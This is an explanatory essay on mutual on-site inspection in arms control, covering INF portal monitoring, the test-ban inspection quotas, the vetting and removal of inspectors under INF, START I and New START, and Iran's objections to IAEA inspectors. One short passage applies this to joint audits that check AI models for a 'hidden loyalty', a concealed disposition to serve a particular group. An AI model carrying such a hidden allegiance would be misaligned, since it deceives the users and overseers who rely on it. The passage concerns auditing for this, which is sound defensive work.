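# Joint inspection by mutually distrustful states: arms control practice and its use for auditing AI models

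## Why rival states inspect each other

An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility to check what its owner has declared, under rules both sides have agreed on. In nuclear arms control, the inspectors have often worked for the owner's chief rival. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile bases and station inspectors permanently at the gates of two factories, though neither government trusted the other.

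On 2 July 1988 Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led 24 American inspectors to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city with a large missile factory. The same day, Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for American missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had come into force a month earlier. It gave each side the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the official US history. The inspectors could never enter the plant. They watched the gates, checked what came out and patrolled the fence, which is called portal monitoring. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, neither country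 had accepted anything like it at an arms factory before.

Soviet engineers built the Americans three dormitories and an office block beside the Votkinsk plant. The furnishings came from the United States, some of them on ten cargo flights that landed in January 1989 at 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The American team included linguists, electronics technicians and chefs. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors observed every vehicle that left the plant. If a vehicle was large enough to hold a missile stage, they measured its cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colonel George Connell, who alternated with Englund as commander at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". The two sides still got on well. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) reports at least half a dozen marriages between people who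 met at the Votkinsk gate.

### What satellites could not see

Both governments already watched each other from a distance, using what treaties call national technical means. These are satellites and other intelligence systems that a state runs without the other side's help, and they can be very good. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Washington relied on them alone when it judged that Russia might briefly have exceeded a warhead limit in 2024.

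The Votkinsk plant was harder to monitor by satellite. It had assembled the SS-20, a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Satellites could photograph the railcars but could not detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a sealed canister.

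The treaty let the Americans weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its opened canister. These checks would miss most of the Soviet plant's output, but Soviet planners could not know which missiles the inspectors would choose, so smuggling out even one SS-20 risked detection. The American plant at Magna had stopped making motors for the banned American missile in 1987, and the United States opened it to inspection for reciprocity.

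### Three inspections or seven

For decades before this, Moscow had refused to admit inspectors, and this had already prevented one major treaty. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the obstacle, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. That year, a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts would catch 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and how anyone would decide to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

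In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three were enough and that any more would amount to spying. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three in late 1961, then offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

A misunderstanding then made matters worse. Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had spoken informally twice with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official overview of the diplomatic record. By then Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three.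 Wittner writes in *Looking Back* that Khrushchev felt betrayed when President John F. Kennedy asked for more. The delegations then held ten private meetings in January 1963 and exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise, but the Soviet side broke off the talks on the 31st, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*.

On 15 April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev. They pointed out that the West had come down from about twenty inspections to seven, and said the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve". They suggested a quota spread over several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly than an annual one. The letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also described a second deadlock. Khrushchev wanted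 to fix the number before working out the procedures, but the Western governments would not settle on a number until they knew how an inspection would work. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on the procedures.

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would permit no inspections, according to a State Department *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that called for inspectors, and both superpowers routinely continued them.

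A third State Department *Editorial Note* includes a July 1962 dispatch from Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow. Thompson reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing Soviet weakness. Khrushchev's memoirs support this view. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The talk of spying also had some basis, since President Dwight Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers".

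Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. This explanation fits the bargaining of 1963 better than it fits the original figure of twenty, which was based on a sampling rule.

By the time of the INF talks, Soviet negotiators were themselves proposing that Americans operate sensors at Votkinsk. Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership explains much of the change. The form of the inspection probably also helped, because inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside one named factory and examined what left it, so the host knew in advance what they would see. Under a test ban, inspectors might have gone to the site of any tremor and seen whatever else was nearby.

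### The agreements and where they stand

Most inspection practice comes from three treaties between Washington and Moscow and from a worldwide system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and these checks are called safeguards.

| Agreement | What it limits | Who inspects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
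| IAEA safeguards, required under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Use of civilian nuclear material for weapons | IAEA staff inspect states | In force |
| INF Treaty, signed 1987 | Bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides inspect each other | Inspections ended in 2001, the treaty in 2019 |
| START I, signed 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers for each side | The two sides inspect each other | Expired 5 December 2009 |
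| New START, signed 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers for each side | The two sides inspect each other | Expired 5 February 2026 |

American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk longer than the INF Treaty alone would have allowed. INF monitoring ended at both factories on 31 May 2001, but START I had given the United States a separate right to monitor the Votkinsk gate from January 1995, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). That right expired with START I in 2009, and New START did not renew it. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of fielding a banned missile.

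New START combined satellite monitoring with data exchanges and inspections to confirm the data (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). The parties extended it once, in 2021, for the five years its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after inspections had already stopped. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the numerical limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently sent no answer before the treaty expired.

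Nothing binding has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. In July, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) found no legally binding restrictions on US or Russian nuclear forces and no negotiations towards any. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

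The presidents of China, Russia and the United States then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, and President Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mutual inspection of nuclear forces is well documented, but no states are currently carrying it out, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory any time soon.

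### Two arrangements and their vocabulary

Under the three US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, states inspect each other. Each government is sometimes the inspecting party, which sends inspectors, and sometimes the inspected party, or host, whose site they examine. This gives both a reason to behave, because a host that obstructs inspectors can expect the same treatment for its own inspectors abroad. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the way Americans were treating the Soviet team at Magna, Utah, and Englund and Connell frequently flew there to check. US officials repeatedly settled on two principles, adherence to the treaty and equal treatment at both sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

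Under IAEA safeguards, employees of an international agency inspect states, which send no inspectors in return. Such a system can cover countries that have no rival able to inspect them, but governments must first agree on who runs it. The test-ban negotiators could not agree, because the Western drafts put a single administrator in charge of a worldwide detection system, while Moscow wanted a three-member body. Khrushchev objected that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party".

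The two arrangements share much of their vocabulary. In designation, one side proposes a named person as an inspector and the other accepts or refuses. Escorts are the host's officials who accompany inspectors and carry out some steps for them; at Magna they watched the Soviet team measure cargo and confirmed the results. A joint commission is a standing body, with members from both parties, that takes up questions the inspectors could not settle on site. Inspectors also leave tamper-indicating seals on containers and equipment. Nobody can open and replace these seals without leaving a trace.

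Inspection equipment may need two kinds of checks. In authentication, the inspecting party checks that an instrument works as specified and gives truthful readings. In certification, the host checks that the instrument is safe and reveals no secrets. The X-ray scanner that the Americans brought to Votkinsk needed certification above all. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, then the equipment and its operating procedures, before it could scan a single railcar, the Federation of American Scientists reports. If the Soviets had supplied the scanner, the Americans would have had the harder job of authenticating it. Where the measurement is secret, the parties may need an information barrier, a combination of technology and procedures that turns the reading into a limited answer such as yes or no.

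### The same problem with an AI model

Governments may soon want this kind of access to AI models. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever copies the weights has the model. A government may fear that a rival's model, or one that both countries will rely on, has a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group. The developer can hire an auditor and publish a clean report, but a rival government has little reason to accept an auditor the developer chose. A joint audit, in which teams answering to both governments examine the same model, would address that objection but raise Khrushchev's, since access that reassures the visitor may also expose the host's secrets and weaknesses. Daley applies the 1963 dispute to a possible US–Chinese agreement to monitor the computing power used to train AI. Applying it to hidden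 loyalties is an inference from the treaty record. There is at least stated political interest in limiting AI. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

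## Objecting to named inspectors in the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties

A government that agrees to inspections still has to decide which of its rival's citizens to admit. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) reports that the Americans who prepared to visit Soviet missile bases in 1988 included former military attachés to Moscow, officers with degrees in Soviet studies, and Russian linguists. The Defense Intelligence College ran their training courses. Their expertise made them good inspectors but also gave Soviet counterintelligence a reason to keep some of them out. Washington had the same worry about Soviet inspectors. The director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) chose the deputy director for counterintelligence at the Pentagon's new On-Site Inspection Agency, which sent out the American teams and escorted the Soviet ones.

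But a host with an unlimited right to refuse inspectors could have blocked inspections without turning one down, by rejecting every name or taking months to answer. The INF Treaty, START I and New START dealt with this by vetting inspectors separately from the visits. Each side sent a long list of names in advance, and the other had a fixed time to respond. Anyone accepted could take part in later inspections without a new review.

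### Lists, answers and visas under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspections could begin 30 days later. By 2 June, each government had to give the other side three lists of up to 200 names each. One was for inspectors who would make short visits to missile bases and other sites, one was for the portal monitors who would live beside the factories at Votkinsk and Magna, and one was for aircrews. Inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them.

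The reviewing government had to answer within 20 days of receiving the lists and issue visas within 30 days of receiving them. The visas had to be valid for at least two years. This schedule left almost no spare time before the first inspections, but teams from both countries boarded their aircraft on 1 July, the first day the treaty allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. Either side could change its lists later, and new names went through the same review.

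Before each visit, the inspecting party also told the host who was coming. This gave the host time to prepare, but no new opportunity to vet the team. A 20-day review before every visit would have given the host 20 days' warning. Under START I, inspectors on a short-notice visit could land 16 hours after their government announced them, because the host had cleared them long before.

### What silence meant

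The INF Treaty had different rules for portal monitors and short-visit inspectors. If a government found a proposed monitor "unacceptable", it had to say so within 20 days, and the name came off the list. It did not have to give a reason. If it said nothing, the monitor stayed on the list, although the treaty did not explicitly say that silence meant acceptance.

For short-visit inspectors and aircrew, the reviewing government had to state its agreement to each person within the same 20 days. The treaty gave no grounds for withholding agreement. Read literally, it obliged each government to accept everyone on the list. But the host's duty to issue visas covered only people it had agreed to, which implies that it might not agree to some of them. The treaty also had no rule for a missed deadline. A government that didn't answer in time would have broken its duty, but the inspector would still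 have had no right to a visa.

On this reading, if the host did not respond, a monitor was admitted but a short-visit inspector was not. This seems backwards, since the monitor would stay much longer. Probably only the rule for monitors was meant as a veto, which a host could use freely but had to use in time. The negotiators seem to have expected hosts to agree routinely to short-visit inspectors, and to have left serious objections to a separate rule on removal.

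Under that rule, a host could demand the removal of anyone who had broken the inspection rules, had ever committed a crime on its territory, or had previously been sentenced for a crime or expelled. Crimes in the allied countries where the two sides kept their missiles, such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, also counted, as did expulsion by one of those countries. The sending government had to strike the name off the list immediately and withdraw the person if they were already in the host country or one of those allied countries. The host decided for itself whether one of these grounds applied.

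### START I wrote down the grounds

START I allowed 12 types of inspection, as well as permanent monitoring at missile plants, so it needed more people. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* limits each side to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors. The protocol also replaced the vague INF rule on short-visit inspectors with an explicit one. A government could object to a proposed inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory, or if it had convicted or expelled them. It could still refuse a monitor simply as unacceptable, and could now refuse aircrew on the same basis.

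The US government explained these choices in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The limits of 400 and 300 gave each side enough people to draw on while keeping the background checks manageable. Aircrew lists had no limit because staff turnover at the US Military Airlift Command was too high to set one. Monitors raised greater counterintelligence concerns than inspectors because they would spend more time in the country and have more freedom to move around.

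Most short visits under the INF Treaty could last no more than 24 hours at the site, or 32 if the escorts agreed, but monitors lived beside the factory and could travel up to 50 kilometres from it in their free time, with the escorts' permission. They also got to know local people, as the marriages at the Votkinsk gate suggest. An intelligence officer posted there would have had far more chance to recruit sources than one on a day's visit to a missile base, and would also have been more exposed to recruitment.

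A free veto over monitors also did less damage to verification than one over short-visit inspectors would have done. The inspecting party did not have to replace everyone at a plant at once, so if the host refused one newcomer, the others could keep watching the gate while their government proposed someone else. A short-visit team might have lost its leader or its only missile specialist on the day it was due to travel.

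START I required a government to answer within 20 days on every person proposed, including monitors, so it could no longer accept a monitor by saying nothing. As under the INF Treaty, it had to issue visas only to people it had accepted, and no rule treated a late answer as acceptance. If it missed the deadline, the other side could complain but could not send the person in the meantime.

A government had to give its reason for objecting to someone already on a list. To object to a newly proposed inspector, it needed one of the permitted grounds but did not have to state which one in its notice. The sending side might then have had to ask whether its candidate had an old conviction or had left the country under an expulsion order that the sending side did not know about.

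Once a government had accepted a monitor or aircrew member, it could have that person removed only on the same grounds as an inspector, namely indictment, conviction, expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules. It could therefore reject a monitor on vague suspicion only during the 20-day review.

### Limits on changing the lists

Under START I, each side could amend its lists at most once every 21 days, adding no more than 30 inspectors, 25 monitors and 25 aircrew each time. These limits were meant partly to limit the work of the FBI, which checked the backgrounds of proposed Soviet inspectors and monitors. The reviewing government had 20 days to respond, so it could finish with one batch of names before the next arrived.

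These limits kept the host from receiving too many unfamiliar names at once, but they also prevented the inspecting party from quickly rebuilding its list after losing many inspectors. At 30 names every 21 days, replacing all 400 inspectors would have taken 14 amendments and about nine months. The inspecting party therefore had good reason to keep its list full and to propose people the other side was unlikely to reject.

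### New START and the freer veto over aircrew

New START had no portal monitoring, so it had no list of monitors. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives a limit of 300 inspectors, but each side decided how many aircrew to list. The governments had to exchange their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force and issue visas within another 30 days, in time for inspections to begin on day 60. They could amend the lists every 45 days, by up to 30 inspectors and 25 aircrew at a time.

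A host could still object to an inspector on the three grounds from START I, and it could now also refuse anyone previously removed at its demand for breaking the inspection rules. Under START I, the other side could in principle have proposed such a person again, although the host could then have demanded their removal a second time for the same breach.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* set the rules for removing people who had already been accepted. A host could have an inspector removed for indictment, conviction, expulsion or a breach of the rules, and an aircrew member removed whenever it decided that the person was unacceptable. In both cases the sending government had to recall the person promptly and take the name off the list. START I had required specific grounds for removing aircrew as well.

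Commercial flights may explain why governments came to let each other reject aircrew more freely. At the start of INF inspections, all American teams flew to and from the Soviet Union on US Air Force planes, so a host could have blocked an inspection by rejecting the pilots. START I and New START also let inspectors arrive on scheduled commercial flights, so refusing aircrew was inconvenient but could not easily stop a visit. Aircrew also stayed at the airport where they had landed and did not go on to the missile base.

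New START treated silence as agreement for aircraft but not for inspectors. A proposed type of inspection plane was approved unless the other side objected within ten days. The procedure for removing an inspector, however, assumes that the host has already sent notice agreeing to that person, so the host had to make a decision about each one.

| Treaty and role | Names allowed | Grounds for refusing a proposed name | Time to answer | Effect of silence | Grounds for removal after acceptance |
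|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, short-visit inspectors | 200 | None stated | 20 days | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Crime, sentence, expulsion or breach of the rules |
| INF, portal monitors | 200 | Any reason | 20 days | Monitor stays on the list | Crime, sentence, expulsion or breach of the rules |
| INF, aircrew | 200 | None stated | 20 days | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Crime, sentence, expulsion or breach of the rules |
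| START I, inspectors | 400 | Indictment, conviction or expulsion | 20 days | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of the rules |
| START I, monitors | 300 | Any reason | 20 days | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of the rules |
| START I, aircrew | No limit | Any reason | 20 days | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of the rules |
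| New START, inspectors | 300 | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or earlier removal for a breach | Visas due 30 days after the first exchange of lists | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of the rules |
| New START, aircrew | Each side decides | Any reason | Visas due 30 days after the first exchange of lists | No agreement, so no right to a visa | Any reason |

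None of the treaties had a clause on what happened if a government failed to reply about a named person, so the entries on silence are inferred from the rules on answers and visas.

### Why a veto could rarely stop a visit

The long lists gave the inspecting party many replacements. Under New START, each side could carry out only one inspection at a time, with a team of up to ten. A host would have had to strike 291 names from a full list of 300 to leave the other side without a full team. The margin was smaller in the first weeks of the INF Treaty, when ten of the initial inspections could take place at once and occupy 100 of the 200 listed inspectors.

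Having many inspectors did not by itself protect the best ones from objections. Every team had to include at least two speakers of the host's language. Harahan reports that Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, interviewed and chose each team chief himself. He wanted people who knew the Soviet Union and whose judgement he could trust, because they would have no direct communication and would have to settle treaty questions on the spot. He had 20 team chiefs by mid-March 1988, and losing five of them would have hurt the American effort far more than losing 20 junior specialists.

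The limited grounds for objection were therefore at least as important as the long lists. An intelligence background was not a ground for objection. Under START I, Moscow had to accept a proposed short-visit inspector even if it knew he had spent years studying Soviet missiles for the Pentagon, unless he had been indicted, convicted or expelled. The host had to manage the risk in other ways, mainly by controlling where he went and what he could bring.

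A determined host could still have found a way around the limits, because its own authorities decided whom to indict and whom to expel, and the treaties did not require it to justify a charge to the other side. Former attachés were especially vulnerable, because governments often expel each other's attachés in spy disputes that have nothing to do with arms control. But a host that suddenly charged a series of inspectors would have made its intentions obvious. The limits made abuse slower and more visible, but preventing it also depended on each side knowing that the other could respond in kind.

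### Immunity after arrival

Inspectors needed protection from arrest once the host had accepted them, so START I gave inspectors, monitors and aircrew much of the protection that diplomats have. The host could not arrest or detain them, search their papers or prosecute them in its courts. Only their own government could waive their immunity from prosecution, and it had to do so expressly. Their immunity for official acts continued after they went home. In return, they had to obey local law, stay out of the host's internal affairs and do no business for personal profit.

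Monitors received more, since they lived in the host country. They paid no local taxes, and their homes and offices had the same protection as a diplomat's. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the negotiators agreed that this protection covered adjoining attics and basements. It did not cover the operations center, which the host's escorts had a right to enter.

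These protections were almost identical to those in the INF Treaty, but the two treaties handled abuse differently. Under the INF Treaty, the governments consulted on how to prevent it from happening again. Under START I, they consulted on whether an abuse had occurred, and if it had, the inspecting party had to prevent a repetition. The host could not punish an inspector under either treaty. If an inspector broke the inspection rules, the host could only have that person recalled and removed from the list, and the rest of the list remained valid.

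### Refusals in practice

It is unclear how often governments used these powers. Harahan mentions no refusals in describing the American preparations for the first INF inspections, and the other sources consulted document none. Inspections started on time on 1 July 1988, which suggests that neither side used the first review to delay them, but rejecting a few names would not have held them up.

Refusals could also have gone unnoticed. Under START I, the two governments sent objections directly to each other through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and neither had to publish them. A government whose candidate was refused could propose someone else and had little reason to publicize the refusal, particularly if the other side had correctly identified the candidate as an intelligence officer.

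## How states accept and refuse international nuclear inspectors

Under the US–Soviet treaties, a host could reject a short-visit inspector only on a few grounds, such as a conviction or an expulsion. But a state under IAEA safeguards can reject any inspector without giving a reason, and can later withdraw its acceptance of one. In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors that the IAEA relied on there.

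The International Atomic Energy Agency recruits inspectors from many countries, so those sent to a state may include nationals of its rivals. A state that refuses them has no inspectors of its own abroad, so it does not face the retaliation that restrained Washington and Moscow.

### The standard agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards agreements, most of which follow an IAEA model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 contains the basic rule on inspectors, and paragraph 85 sets out the procedure.

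The Director General, who heads the Agency, proposes an official to the state in writing, giving the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it does, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state, and the state must grant any visa the inspector needs "as quickly as possible". If the state objects, the Agency must propose someone else.

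Under paragraph 9, the state can also object "at any other time after a designation has been made". When the state asks for a designation to be withdrawn, the Director General must immediately confirm that it has ended. Neither paragraph limits the grounds for an objection.

The model text has no rule for a state that doesn't answer. The Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so a state can keep an inspector out by not answering, just as it can by refusing. The exception is the start of an agreement, when the Agency has to check the state's first declaration of its nuclear material and the designs of its plants. If the two sides cannot complete the designations for this work within 30 days, the Agency can use temporarily designated inspectors.

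A state usually learns who is coming before each visit, because paragraph 83 requires the Agency to name the inspectors in its notice of a routine inspection. The Agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most others. Because the state can object at any time, it could in principle wait for this notice and then reject an inspector.

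Paragraph 9 also contains the main check on refusals. If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the Agency's 35-nation governing body, "with a view to appropriate action". The paragraph does not define how many refusals are too many or what action would be appropriate. The arrangement is almost as old as the Agency, since a 1960 IAEA document already included the 30-day deadline, the right to object after designation and the referral to the Board.

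### Silence under the Additional Protocol

Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons in the 1980s while under IAEA safeguards. In response, the Agency adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can accept in addition to the standard safeguards agreement. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places and, unlike the standard agreement, treats a state's silence about a proposed inspector as acceptance. The standard agreement and the protocol both appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

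Under Article 11 of the protocol, the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as a safeguards inspector. If the state does not reject the official within three months of receiving the notice, the official counts as designated. The protocol treats the notice as received seven days after the Agency sends it by registered mail, so the state cannot gain time by claiming that it arrived late.

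| | Standard agreement (INFCIRC/153) | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Director General proposes an official (paragraph 85(a)) | Director General gives notice of the Board's approval of an official (Article 11(a)(i)) |
| Time to refuse | 30 days from receipt (paragraph 85(b)) | Three months from receipt (Article 11(a)(i)) |
| Effect of silence | No acceptance, so no designation | Inspector counts as designated |
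| Objection after designation | At any time (paragraphs 9 and 85(d)) | Withdrawal at the state's request (Article 11(a)(ii)) |
| Visas | As quickly as possible (paragraph 86) | Within one month of a request, for multiple entries, valid for at least a year (Article 12) |

The protocol therefore gives a state more time to refuse an inspector, but the state can no longer block one by ignoring the Agency's letters. It can still refuse an inspector before or after designation.

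Iran has never ratified the protocol. It applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran was not applying the protocol when it objected to inspectors in 2007, 2010 and 2023, but the protocol would have allowed those objections.

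### Iran's objections from 2007 to 2023

In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme, Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw the designations of several inspectors. The agency's spokesperson, Melissa Fleming, did not dispute Iran's right to do so. She called the details confidential and said that enough inspectors remained for the agency to do its work (Fleming, 2007, *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*).

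On 10 June 2010, a day after the Security Council adopted further sanctions, Iran objected to two more inspectors. In *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the IAEA expressed full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. It added that its 31 May report on Iran was "fully accurate", which suggests that Iran was objecting to what the two had reported.

Iran's withdrawals of inspectors' designations in 2023 did more damage. In the second week of September, the United States and more than 60 other countries criticized Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at three undeclared sites, according to Axios' *IAEA: Iran expels several inspectors*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany also threatened another resolution at the IAEA. On 16 September, Iran told IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi that it was withdrawing the designations of several inspectors. It had recently removed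 another experienced inspector.

Grossi said these inspectors were among the Agency's most experienced, with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. Such plants increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. The withdrawals removed about one third of the core group of experienced inspectors designated for Iran. Grossi accepted that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" this, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented and said it directly and severely affected inspections.

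Iran's foreign ministry first gave a political reason, blaming "excessive demands" by the four Western governments, which it accused of misusing the Agency for their own purposes, according to Rudaw. This complaint did not accuse the inspectors of doing anything wrong.

Iran gave its legal defence in March 2024, in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). It cited Article 9 of its safeguards agreement, which lets it object to an inspector at any time. It denied that its objections had affected the Agency's ability to inspect, saying that it had accepted 14 new inspectors in October 2023 and February 2024 and that the Agency now had 120 designated inspectors for Iran. It also called the Director General's use of "strongly condemn" unprofessional.

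Iran was right about the law, as Grossi had conceded. Its numbers do not settle the dispute over how the removals affected inspections, because Iran did not say whether any of the 14 new inspectors knew enrichment as well as the people they replaced. In his statement, Grossi did not say how many inspectors had been removed in total or name any inspection that the Agency could no longer carry out. The loss of expertise is clear, but outsiders cannot easily measure its effect on the inspections.

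### Losing a skill one name at a time

Suppose the Agency has designated 120 inspectors for a country, and 12 of them know centrifuges well. The state can remove all 12 by lawfully objecting to each one. The Agency can still fill every team from the remaining 108, but those teams might not notice if the operator connected its centrifuges in a new way.

The Agency can propose other specialists, but they will not know the plants. An inspector who has visited an enrichment hall for years knows its usual layout and which explanations its operators have given before. A replacement with the same training needs many visits to learn this, and the state can then object to the replacement too.

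A state could also exclude a nationality without announcing a ban. The Agency has to give each candidate's nationality in its proposal, so a state that wants no Americans or no Germans can refuse each of them individually. The Agency may also lose skills as a result, since few countries have enrichment plants where a future inspector could gain experience.

Objections may also affect the inspectors who remain. If Iran objected to the two inspectors in 2010 because of their findings, their colleagues had reason to fear losing their own access to the country over a critical report. The Agency can defend inspectors publicly, as it did then, but it cannot keep them on the list if the state objects.

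START I protected experts on short visits from this kind of removal by limiting the grounds for it to a short list. The IAEA's rule is much weaker, probably because so many states have to accept it, including some that would not otherwise admit inspectors from hostile countries.

### The strikes of 2025 and the suspension of cooperation

By the summer of 2025, the dispute over who could inspect Iran's nuclear facilities had become a dispute over whether anyone could. On 12 June the Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began attacking the facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

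UN News (2025) reported that the Iranian parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the Agency and that the president signed the law on 2 July. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and that a domestic law did not change its obligations. He also offered to adapt the inspection procedures to Iran's security concerns.

The most urgent question was what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. The IAEA aims to verify such material every month.

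On 9 September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to restart inspections. Iran then let inspectors into several undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but refused other planned visits. On 11 November it told the Agency that any cooperation depended on a decision by Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Iran had still not admitted inspectors to any of the damaged facilities. After the Board passed a new resolution on 20 November, Araghchi declared the Cairo agreement terminated, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

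Iran nevertheless kept admitting inspectors to undamaged facilities over the winter, Grossi told the Board in March (IAEA, 2026). In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and acts of aggression (CFJC Today, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the Agency stopped all its field work in Iran. It returned only in early June, for one routine inspection at Bushehr, Grossi said in another statement (IAEA, 2026).

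Later that month, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the Agency expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said the deal required access for inspectors. Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

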